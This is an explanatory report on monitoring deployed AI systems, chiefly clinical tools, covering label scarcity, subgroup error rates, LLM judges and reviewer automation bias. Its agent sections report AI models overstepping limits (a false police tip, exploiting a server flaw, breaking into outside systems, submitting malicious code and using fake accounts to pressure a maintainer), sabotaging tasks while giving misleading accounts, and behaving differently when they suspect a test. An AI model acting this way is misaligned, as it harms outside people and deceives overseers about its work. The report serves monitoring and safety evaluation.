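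Labelling a random sample is more reliable, and software can make the estimate from a small sample more precise. Suppose an automatic checker finds errors in 6 percent of 10,000 notes. In a random sample of 200 of those notes, it finds errors in 5 percent, while clinicians find errors in 7 percent. The checker underestimates the error rate by about two percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the notes is 8 percent. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to monitoring live systems. It reduces the number of labels needed most when the checker is nearly as good as the clinicians.

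### When the system's advice changes the outcome

Accuracy is harder to measure when people act on the system's output. Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients are about to develop sepsis, and 60 of them would have done so without treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 cases. The records will show 20 patients with sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so the tool will appear to have been right about 20 percent of the patients it flagged instead of 60 percent. If the treatment improves, the tool's measured accuracy will fall further.

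Lending has a similar problem, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. If the model becomes too strict with some applicants, its record on the loans it approves may even improve.

Running the system in shadow mode first gives a baseline unaffected by its advice. After launch, the log of human decisions at least shows which warnings people acted on. The most informative method is to ignore the system's advice in a small random share of cases. A bank can do this by approving a few applicants just below its cut-off and accepting the losses. A hospital can hardly withhold sepsis warnings it believes in, so it may have to compare similar wards before and after launch, which gives much weaker evidence.

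### Eye2Gene and missing diagnoses

Eye2Gene, a tool tested in the second phase of the UK's AI Airlock, shows how scarce ground truth can be. It examines retinal scans for signs of inherited eye disease and predicts which of 63 genes is responsible. According to its developers' chapter in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), its disease detection was 93 percent accurate on an independent test set. But genetic testing, the gold standard for checking its gene predictions, is inconclusive in over 40 percent of cases.

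Any test that needs 145 confirmed cases would therefore need about 240 patients. A clinic that sees five new patients a month would take four years to reach that number, so the only practical option is to pool results from many clinics. Patients with a confirmed gene are also probably not typical. Laboratories are more likely to fail to confirm a gene when the variant is rare or poorly understood, and the AI may well do worst on the same patients, which would make its measured accuracy too high.

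Monitoring the inputs is an imperfect substitute because, as the developers note, a new scanner can shift the data without affecting diagnostic accuracy. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) also distinguishes statistically detectable changes from those that matter clinically.

Participants in the AI Airlock workshop wanted a simple button for clinicians to mark an output as appropriate or not. This would give faster feedback, although a clinician who doesn't know the responsible gene can't tell whether the prediction was right. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants also agreed that, before deployment, developers should choose which signals to monitor. This is especially important for a rare disease, where each lost case is hard to replace.

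### Octopath and the weekly swings

An average can also hide a change that the labels would reveal. Octopath, a research tool from University College London, analyses digitised cancer slides and counts features such as dividing cells. In one workshop scenario, participants considered a model with a sensitivity (the share of what it should find that it does find) of about 91 percent. This was above the fixed requirement of 90 percent, but the figure varied notably from week to week, which was attributed to changes in the population.

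How worrying such swings are depends on the number of positive cases each week. With 100 a week, chance alone would usually put the measured sensitivity anywhere between about 85 and 97 percent. With 1,000 a week, the range narrows to roughly 89 to 93 percent. A supervisor can check whether the swings are larger than chance would produce by calculating the standard deviation of the weekly figures, which should be about 3 points with 100 positive cases a week. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 6 points or more over eight weeks less than 1 time in 1,000.

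A model's sensitivity can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model finds 95 percent of the positives in common tissue samples and 75 percent in difficult ones. When a fifth of the positives are difficult, its overall sensitivity is 91 percent. In a week when two fifths are difficult, it drops to 87 percent, and in a week when only one in twenty is difficult, it rises to 94 percent. The model was always poor on difficult samples, so retraining it because of "drift" would address the wrong problem. A hospital should break the results down by type of sample, scanner and laboratory before it concludes that the model has changed.

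It is also unclear which labels Octopath should be judged against. Workshop participants heard that it detected 32 percent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that a molecular stain supported a high proportion of its detections. If the pathologists' count is used as the ground truth, many of these correct detections will be counted as errors. The participants discussed giving molecular evidence or patients' survival more weight than the pathologists' agreement. That is reasonable where such evidence exists, but MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* notes that it can be slow to arrive. The participants also doubted that repeated testing on a fixed reference dataset would reveal changes over time. Such testing can't detect a change in the hospital's slides, though it can detect a change in the model.

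These discussions were about a scenario, so they are evidence of what experts would want to monitor, but they don't show how often such swings occur in practice.

### How many cases a small group needs

Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the hospital's patients, and the tool's error rate for them jumps from 5 to 30 percent. If the rate for everyone else stays at 5 percent, the overall rate rises only to 5.5 percent. At that error rate, the score with multipliers of 2 and 0.947 would tend to shrink, so the hospital might never detect the problem from its overall figures.

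The remedy is to keep a separate score for the group. Detecting a rise to 10 percent still takes about 145 labelled cases, but all of them must come from the group. Because the group makes up 2 percent of cases, a random sample would need about 145/0.02 = 7,250 labelled cases. A hospital that labels 100 notes a week would need almost 17 months.

The hospital can reach 145 labelled notes from the group much sooner by choosing which notes to label. If it drafts 1,000 notes a week, about 20 are for patients in the group. By labelling all 20, it could reach 145 in just over seven weeks and still label a random sample of 80 notes a week from everyone else. To do this, the hospital has to record who belongs to the group. Privacy rules or reluctance may prevent that, but without this information nobody can tell whether the group is worse off.

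Monitoring many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 separate groups, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one can reach 64 percent. Raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 400 for every group brings the overall chance back to 5 percent, but doubles the number of labelled cases needed from each group to about 290. It therefore makes sense to choose a few groups in advance, favouring those with little training data or those for whom an error would do the most harm.

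### Fairness monitors

A group's error rate can stay within the limit and still be much worse than other people's. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, built monitors that track such gaps while a system runs. The user writes the fairness requirement as a formula made of probabilities. For a bank, it might be

P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

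The software updates its estimate of this gap after every decision, along with a margin of error that narrows as data accumulate. It needs no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside body could run it. In the researchers' experiments, which included bank loans and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

The method assumes the probabilities stay fixed over time, so the earlier record dilutes any recent change. In a companion paper from the same year, the researchers dealt with systems that change the population they judge, such as a bank whose lending policy gradually alters people's credit scores.

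Unequal treatment is still hard to detect in small groups. If 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to group B and the bank approves half of them, the margin of error on that approval rate is about 22 percentage points, so a 20-point gap between group B and the other applicants could easily be due to chance.

The choice of formula matters even more. Suppose 80 percent of the applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 60 percent in group B, and the bank approves exactly those who would. The formula above gives a gap of 20 points, but one that compares approval rates only among people who would repay gives a gap of zero. Both are common definitions of fairness, and monitoring can't show which to use. The first is far easier to monitor because it needs no repayment data, while the second requires the bank to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A regulator should be wary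 if a firm picks the first only because it is easier to monitor.

### DeepX and darker skin

For a tool that looks for cancer, the most important gap between patient groups is in the share of cancers it misses. DeepX, another tool in the Airlock, analyses images of skin lesions and recommends whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Workshop participants considering its use in pharmacies were concerned that UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, and that overall figures might not reveal worse results for those patients. They also noted that training images often come from patients a clinician has already selected, while a pharmacy will see a wider range of lesions.

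Collecting enough live results to answer the question would take far too long. If 2 percent of the people scanned have darker skin and 1 percent of their lesions are cancerous, collecting 145 cancers from this group would take 725,000 scans. Patients whom the tool doesn't refer may never have a biopsy, so the missed cancers are the ones least likely to appear in the data. To find them, dermatologists would have to examine a random sample of the lesions that the tool didn't flag, with extra cases from patients with darker skin.

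The participants discussed filling the gap with images from other countries or with synthetic ones. Foreign images of real, biopsied lesions seem the better option if the cameras and patients are similar enough. The participants were more cautious about synthetic images, especially for retraining, because such images can amplify existing biases. They supported in principle agreeing in advance on how the company may retrain the model if a gap appears. The company would also have to show that improving results for one group hadn't made them worse for another.

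None of this protects the first patients. The workshop's other option was to limit the tool's approved use to the groups for which it has good evidence. This is safe but would deny some people a faster referral. A compromise would be to let everyone use the tool but have a dermatologist check every "no referral" result for patients with darker skin. Those checks would also supply the missing labels.

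## Monitoring applications built on language models

A monitor can count errors in referral decisions once it has the labels, because each decision is either right or wrong. Errors in a drafted clinical note are harder to count. A note may contain forty statements, one of them false, and two notes with almost no wording in common can be equally accurate. Software can count words, blank fields and doctors' edits, but these counts don't separate true sentences from invented ones. For example, if a note says that a patient never worked with asbestos when nobody asked, that sentence is invented, but it reads the same as if the patient had said it.

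AI agents cause a related problem. A tool that can only renew prescriptions has a short list of possible actions. An agent with a web browser can do most of what a person can do online, so nobody can list every harmful action in advance. Fixed rules still catch the dangers that somebody has thought of. For the rest, developers mainly use four methods:

- **Source checks.** Software splits the output into statements and looks for support for each one in the transcript or record. This catches inventions but not omissions, such as a missing allergy. If the transcription software misheard a dose, the note will match the transcript and still be wrong.
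- **Classifiers.** A classifier is a model trained to sort text or actions into a few categories, such as harmful and harmless. It can be fast enough to block an action, but it knows only the categories in its training.
- **LLM judges.** A judge answers written questions about an output, so a team can change what it checks by editing the questions. Its answers can be wrong too.
- **Action logs.** A record of the forms, messages and files an agent sent doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Someone, or some software, has to read it.

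### The TORTUS study

TORTUS, a real counterpart to the hypothetical note-writer, transcribes consultations and drafts notes and referral letters. Its maker, TORTUS AI, certified it as a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, because its purpose is to support documentation. If invented content in the notes began to influence diagnoses or prescriptions, the tool would in effect function as a higher-risk device. In the second phase of the AI Airlock, in 2025 and 2026, the company tried to measure how often this scope drift happens and reported the results in its chapter of the MHRA's case study report.

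The company also tested two safeguards. A filter, which it calls the Shell, compares the draft with the transcript and any background the doctor typed in. It removes or rewrites unsupported content, then checks the rewritten text. A guardrail screens the background text and is meant to stop instructions that would push the tool beyond its purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan.

The researchers ran each consultation with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both. All four versions handled the same consultations, so none could look worse just because it had more difficult patients.

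The virtual tests used 100 simulated consultations, each with an added instruction, such as asking the tool to include the most likely diagnosis. The live tests used 580 real consultations in shadow mode. Doctors kept using the normal product while a separate system ran the transcripts through the four versions, without storing the patients' data or showing it to the researchers. This protected privacy, but it also makes verdicts on the live notes hard to recheck.

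The scoring had four steps:

1. Software split each note into chunks, which are short pieces of text.
2. It checked whether the transcript supported each chunk.
3. For each unsupported chunk, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 acted as judge and answered three yes-or-no questions. Would the text add or change a diagnosis? Would it start, stop or alter a medicine? Could it plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way?
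4. A single "yes" about a single chunk counted the whole note as drifting.

One flagged chunk recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, but the doctor had never given that advice. The judge's stated reasons were that the entry could affect when the patient sought care and that it wrongly implied the doctor had given a warning.

| Safeguards switched on | Virtual notes with scope drift | Live notes with scope drift |
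|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Filter only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The company's significance tests used the share of drifting chunks in each note, not the share of notes. The filter had a clear effect on that measure in both virtual and live tests, while the guardrail had one only in the virtual tests. The company attributes the guardrail's live result to real users rarely trying to manipulate the tool.

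In the live figures, the share of drifting notes fell from 39 to 30 percent when the guardrail ran alone, but the fall probably has another cause, such as the language model writing a different note each time it runs. The guardrail only screens typed background, and doctors had typed any in just 87 of the 580 consultations. If those notes drifted at the average rate, about 34 of them drifted without safeguards, and preventing all 34 would have lowered the overall rate by only six percentage points. The company also found no effect when it analysed the 87 consultations separately.

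Running the filter alone gave a live rate of 17 percent, slightly better than the 20 percent with both safeguards. A gap of three points in 580 notes could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the guardrail does harm. But the result does show that the filter accounts for the fall from 39 to 20 percent. The reason to keep the guardrail is to protect against rare deliberate misuse, which the virtual tests simulated but which hardly occurred in the live tests.

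### What the drift rate measures

The judge's third question is very broad, since almost any false statement in a medical record could plausibly affect some decision. The judge appears to have answered "yes" for nearly everything it was given. In the virtual tests without safeguards, about 2.1 percent of chunks lacked support and 2.2 percent counted as drift. In live use the figures were 3.0 and 2.9 percent, although they come from samples of different sizes. The drift rate is therefore close to a count of invented content. A regulator who wants to know how often the tool strays into diagnosis needs the judge's answers to each question separately.

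For the virtual notes with both safeguards on, the company reports those answers at rates of 0.3 percent for diagnosis, 1 percent for prescriptions and 12 percent for other effects. The last figure can't be right if only 10 percent of notes drifted at all, but the breakdown still suggests that most of the remaining drift was in the vaguest category, other effects.

The study has other limits. It measured what the tool added to notes but not what it left out. It scored drafts, which doctors must review before the notes enter the record, so the 20 percent figure applies to drafts and may not hold for records. The simulated consultations leaned heavily towards infections. The company ran and analysed the tests itself, and the MHRA published the chapter as the company's own view.

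The filter and the drift score also both check for text that the source doesn't support. If both miss the same kind of invented text, the filter will seem more effective than it is. Clinicians would have to read some of the notes that passed the filter to find out whether this is happening.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty notes it flags, and its specificity is the share of good notes it passes. If the true rate of faulty notes is *p*, then

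observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The last term consists of good notes that the judge flagged by mistake. Solving for *p* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If TORTUS's judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, correcting for its errors would lower the observed 39 percent to about 36 percent (0.29/0.8) and the observed 20 percent to 12.5 percent (0.10/0.8). The safeguards would then have removed about two thirds of the drift instead of half, because false flags inflate a low rate proportionally more than a high one.

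Other assumptions give very different answers. None of the values in this table is a measurement of TORTUS's judge:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed 39% becomes | Observed 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 36% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 27% | 0% |
| 70% | 98% | 54% | 26% |

The formula can also expose a bad assumption. If we assume a specificity of 80 percent, the 17 percent for the filter alone becomes minus 4 percent, which is impossible. Unless chance variation explains this result, the judge must have passed at least 83 percent of the good notes in that group.

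High specificity is harder to reach for whole notes than for single chunks. If the scoring wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of good chunks, a note of 40 good chunks still has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag. That chance rises with length, so a new template that lengthens notes could set off an alarm even if the notes are no less accurate.

The correction also depends on how many notes were used to estimate the judge's error rates. If the judge passes 90 of 100 notes that clinicians have found to be good, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 percent. With sensitivity fixed at 90 percent, if the judge flags 20 percent of all notes, the true share of bad notes could be anywhere from 4 to 17 percent.

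The judge's error rates may change when a safeguard is added. A filter removes the most obvious fabrications first. If the judge misses more of the subtler ones that remain, its sensitivity falls, and a correction based on the old value makes the filter look more effective than it is. Clinicians therefore need to label notes from each version of the system.

### Checking a judge against clinicians

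As with Doctronic's renewals, a high rate of agreement can hide missed errors. Suppose clinicians find 20 faulty notes among 200, and the judge also flags 20, but only 10 of those are ones the clinicians found. The two agree on 180 notes, or 90 percent, although the judge missed half the faulty ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Here, two reviewers who each flagged a random tenth of the notes would agree 82 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. For a safety monitor, though, the sensitivity of 50 percent is more useful.

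Clinicians also disagree with one another, so a team should have at least two of them label the same notes independently. If they often disagree about a question, it is probably badly worded, and no judge can answer it reliably. TORTUS's questions may have this problem. At the Airlock workshop where the company hoped to develop them, participants couldn't agree where helpful documentation ends and decision support begins. The company wrote the questions later and used an LLM judge because time was short and the method could handle thousands of consultations. NHS England, which tested a summarisation tool in the same phase, used questions derived from clinicians.

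Replacing the judge model can change the results even if the notes stay the same. When TORTUS AI compared models on a simpler task, sorting its roughly 490 simulated consultations by medical specialty, GPT-4 left 17 notes unclassified and GPT-5 left none. The log should record the judge's version and questions, and a new judge should score the old labelled notes before it scores live ones.

According to the MHRA's summary, participants in the same workshop wanted companies to monitor the model, its instructions and the clinical outcomes together. They also doubted that patients could tell when a tool had gone beyond its purpose, and suggested that outside clinicians and the health system could act as "smoke detectors". This would give the monitor labels that don't depend on the company's own judge.

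### The false police tip

Monitoring an agent means checking mainly what it did, rather than what it wrote. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions banned destructive submissions, purchases and logins, but not filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description.

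Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only on 7 October. They then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

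Detection was delayed because no one read the log, which contained the evidence from the first day. A count of errors or crashes would not have revealed the tip, since the form went through normally. A daily list of forms sent to outside websites would probably have exposed it much sooner, provided someone read the list. Better software wouldn't have shortened the separate nine-day delay between discovery and the call to the police.

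The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions on data. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Most of the cases were what it calls persistence, where a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Suspending access is a sensible control while the monitor takes months to detect these cases.

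### Searching millions of logs

People can't read everything that agents do at a large laboratory, so software has to choose what they see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how this can fail. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems. It had overlooked another set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which it discovered in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Judging the transcripts more accurately wouldn't have helped, because the search didn't include that set.

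Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A low-compute first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Two-stage searches of this kind are practical, but the second stage can't recover anything the first missed. False alarms are also a burden when incidents are so rare. A reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000 would produce about 9,200 false alarms from 9.2 million transcripts, and people would have to find the four real break-ins among them.

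Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors tests as they run. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier looks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, the software blocks that action, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the long wait for a log search, but only for behaviour the classifier was built to recognise. An outside review by METR, published in October 2026, also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

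### Actions are better evidence than explanations

Some monitors read an agent's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself as it works out what to do. This can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, some models that had a record of sabotaging a task continued to sabotage it. When Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did this, it gave an innocent account of its work that its reasoning contradicted in 65 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. A monitor that read only the final account would have missed much of the sabotage.

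Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by UK AISI, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI found no real-world harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

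Mythos 5 had reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet access and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and not part of the exercise. With all 16, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs, although it usually answered correctly when asked separately whether the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

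Asking a system whether its plan is safe is therefore a weak check on what it will do. Searching its reasoning for signs of concern isn't much better. In the replay, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In an earlier Anthropic incident, the company's own monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A judge should assess what the agent did and to whom before reading its reasons.

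### When a system recognises a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, never did.

The researchers say they can't confidently credit this large fall to better alignment, meaning that the models act more as intended. The newer models were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models may behave better everywhere, or only when they recognise a test.

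A system that recognizes a trial can also behave more dangerously than it would in real use. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted the attack in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent of runs it stated that the responses from its software tools were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed real people were involved. A trial can therefore understate or overstate the danger, depending on what the system believes about the trial.

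GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero because neither ever tried to deliver the code, but their reasons differed. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might well act differently if the obstacles were gone. A monitor that logs only completed actions would not capture this difference, so it should also record attempts and why they stopped.

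A trial gives a regulator less evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which would normally put the upper limit on its rate of attempts at about 1 percent, by the 3/*n* rule. If a model recognised the test in 80 percent of 300 such runs, only the other 60 would provide much evidence about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the limit would rise to 5 percent. Even that figure assumes that a model always writes down its suspicion, which nobody can verify.

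These were hacking exercises with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so the rates are not direct evidence about a tool that drafts notes or renews prescriptions. The problem of inference still applies to supervised trials. A note-writer in shadow mode receives real consultations, with little to indicate that nobody will use its drafts. An agent in shadow mode is harder to test because it needs replies from the pharmacy's computer, which someone has to simulate. If the simulation is crude, the agent may detect it. Replaying replies from real past cases should help, as should comparing the agent's behaviour during the trial and after launch.

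Models can also mistake live use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal traffic. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. In a hospital, a monitor that can read the agent's reasoning should raise an alarm if the agent decides that a patient is fictional.

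## Checking whether human reviewers still catch errors

When a monitor can't distinguish a true sentence from an invented one, a person usually has to review it. Human review counts as a safeguard because reviewers often have information the software lacks. A doctor may remember what the patient said, and a radiologist can look at the scan as well as the AI's finding. Reviewers can also stop an error before it reaches the patient, as doctors do in the first stage of Utah's pilots.

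Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But errors that common gave reviewers good reason to read carefully, and they have less reason to do so when a tool is more reliable.

### Why reliable systems weaken review

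Suppose a doctor reviews 20 draft notes a day, each taking three minutes to read properly, and one note in 100 contains a serious error. The doctor spends about five hours reading for every error found. Skimming saves most of that time, but the doctor may never hear about the errors they miss.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how strongly advice can sway experts. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would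 accept, so these figures don't predict error rates in ordinary practice.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A supervisor therefore can't treat frequent rejection of a system's output as proof of good review.

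### Why the agreement rate is ambiguous

The easiest thing to monitor is how often reviewers accept the system's output. This agreement rate rises when the system improves, but also when reviewers stop checking. The table shows both cases for 1,000 outputs, assuming that reviewers wrongly reject 2 percent of the good ones:

| Situation | Faulty outputs | Reviewers catch | Agreement rate | Errors that get through |
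|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 80% | 90.2% | 20 |
| The system improves | 50 | 80% | 94.1% | 10 |
| Reviewers check less | 100 | 40% | 94.2% | 60 |

The last two rows look almost identical on a dashboard, although six times as many errors get through in the second of them.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied about 117,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large American hospital system, from before and after its hospitals introduced an AI that flags suspected clots. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12 percent in the second. The researchers say the radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or may have begun to defer to it. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and liability.

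Patient deaths stayed roughly level, which is reassuring, but deaths are too crude a measure to settle the question. Follow-up scans don't settle it either, because only 3.8 percent of patients had another scan within 30 days, and by then treatment may have dissolved a clot that was present at the first scan.

### The FAMOS trial

FAMOS, the monitoring service that Newton's Tree tested in the AI Airlock's pilot phase, combines the agreement rate with two other measures. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes all three:

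- **Input quality** tracks changes and anomalies in the data that the AI receives.
- **AI output values** track what the AI reports over time, to detect drift.
- **Human–AI agreement** tracks how often staff accept the AI's output.

The dashboard has three views. A manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its own products at every site. A hospital sees every AI product it uses and can examine the underlying data. An oversight body, such as the MHRA or NHS England, sees combined trends across products and sites but no individual-level data. It could therefore see that agreement was rising but would have to ask the hospital whether the accepted outputs were right.

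The trial used two commercial chest X-ray tools, from Qure.ai and Annalise, at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. It ran on stored X-rays, so the results didn't affect anyone's care. The MHRA's report contained only an interim analysis. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues published the final results in September 2026 in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

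FAMOS processed 898 X-rays in Leeds and 564 in Glasgow, and took 20 seconds on average to display the results. In Leeds it flagged 78 X-rays as unusual, and the researchers traced 90 percent of these to real image problems, such as poor positioning. They had set the threshold to flag roughly the most unusual tenth, so the number flagged is not very informative by itself.

The software checked the output values by testing whether the odds that the AI would report each finding had doubled or halved, after adjusting for age and sex. It raised four alarms, including one for too many reports of a mass in the middle of the chest. Each test had about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for running many tests. If the two products had 40 findings between them, testing each in both directions would produce about four false alarms. The researchers didn't introduce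 a known fault, so the trial did not measure how reliably FAMOS would detect one.

Glasgow has no final results for these two measures. The platform kept the raw data for only 30 days, and the team tried to extract them too late. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic extraction.

To measure agreement, four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. Two readers were assigned to each AI product. They could accept the AI's output only if they agreed with every finding in it.

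| | Leeds | Glasgow |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Three radiographers with over ten years' experience, one trainee radiologist | Four trainee radiologists |
| Working conditions | Dedicated sessions between 9am and 5pm | Irregular hours, including nights, alongside clinical duties |
| Estimated agreement, first session | 72% | 71% |
| Estimated agreement, tenth session | 70% | 83% |
| Readers who crossed the control limits | None | None |

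The estimates come from the researchers' statistical model, which assumed that all the readers at a site changed at the same pace. The rise in Glasgow was statistically significant (p = 0.02), while the small fall in Leeds was not. The control limits marked how far each reader's agreement could move by chance. One Glasgow reader's agreement rose towards the upper limit, another's drifted down, and the other two showed no sustained trend. Because the Glasgow readers evidently changed at different paces, the p-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

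### What the trial says about automation bias

The manufacturers did not update either product during the trial, so improvement in the AI can't explain the rise in Glasgow. The X-rays were a random sample, which makes a steady shift towards easier cases unlikely, though the researchers didn't sort them by difficulty. If the rise wasn't chance, the readers probably changed. They may have checked less or learned which of the AI's findings to trust.

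Nobody established the right answer for each X-ray, so the trial can't distinguish these explanations. Luis and colleagues say so and describe the trend as a signal to investigate. Earlier, the MHRA's summary had reported "a pattern of over-reliance", and Newton's Tree's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* had said that one site showed higher automation bias. Neither the interim data nor the final data support such firm claims.

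The trial also can't show whether experience or working hours caused the difference, because Glasgow had both the less experienced readers and the worse hours. Separating the two would require trainees and experienced readers to work both kinds of shift. An expert panel could still establish the right answers for the 180 X-rays at each site. If the AI was wrong on 10 percent of them, each reader saw 18 wrong outputs, so pooling the readers' results might show whether they accepted more wrong outputs in later sessions.

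### Testing reviewers on known errors

A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 used cases with known answers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues asked ten mammogram readers to interpret cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool. The tool was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the final set, missing a cancer in 14 and marking healthy tissue in the other 14.

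For the cancers the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Among the healthy patients the tool had wrongly flagged, the readers correctly cleared 21 percent without AI and 39 percent with it.

This is strong evidence that an AI that misses a finding can mislead a reviewer, because each reader was compared with their own unaided work. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in a clinic, where errors are much rarer. The result also suggests that hospitals should audit cases in which the AI found nothing. Radiologists in the American hospitals agreed with 97 percent of negative results, so a monitor that checked only the alarms they rejected would overlook most of the cases where a cancer or clot could be missed.

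### Do reviewers lose their skill?

Automation bias affects decisions made with the AI. A reviewer who has relied on the AI for months might also become worse at working without it, which would make them less able to catch its errors or take over if it failed.

Evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in a Polish study, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their clinics introduced AI. The study compared periods before and after that change, so something else may have changed too.

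Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of a tool that highlights possible polyps. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
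| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. This makes a large and universal loss of skill less likely, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. Some of the inexperienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

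### Other signals of careful review

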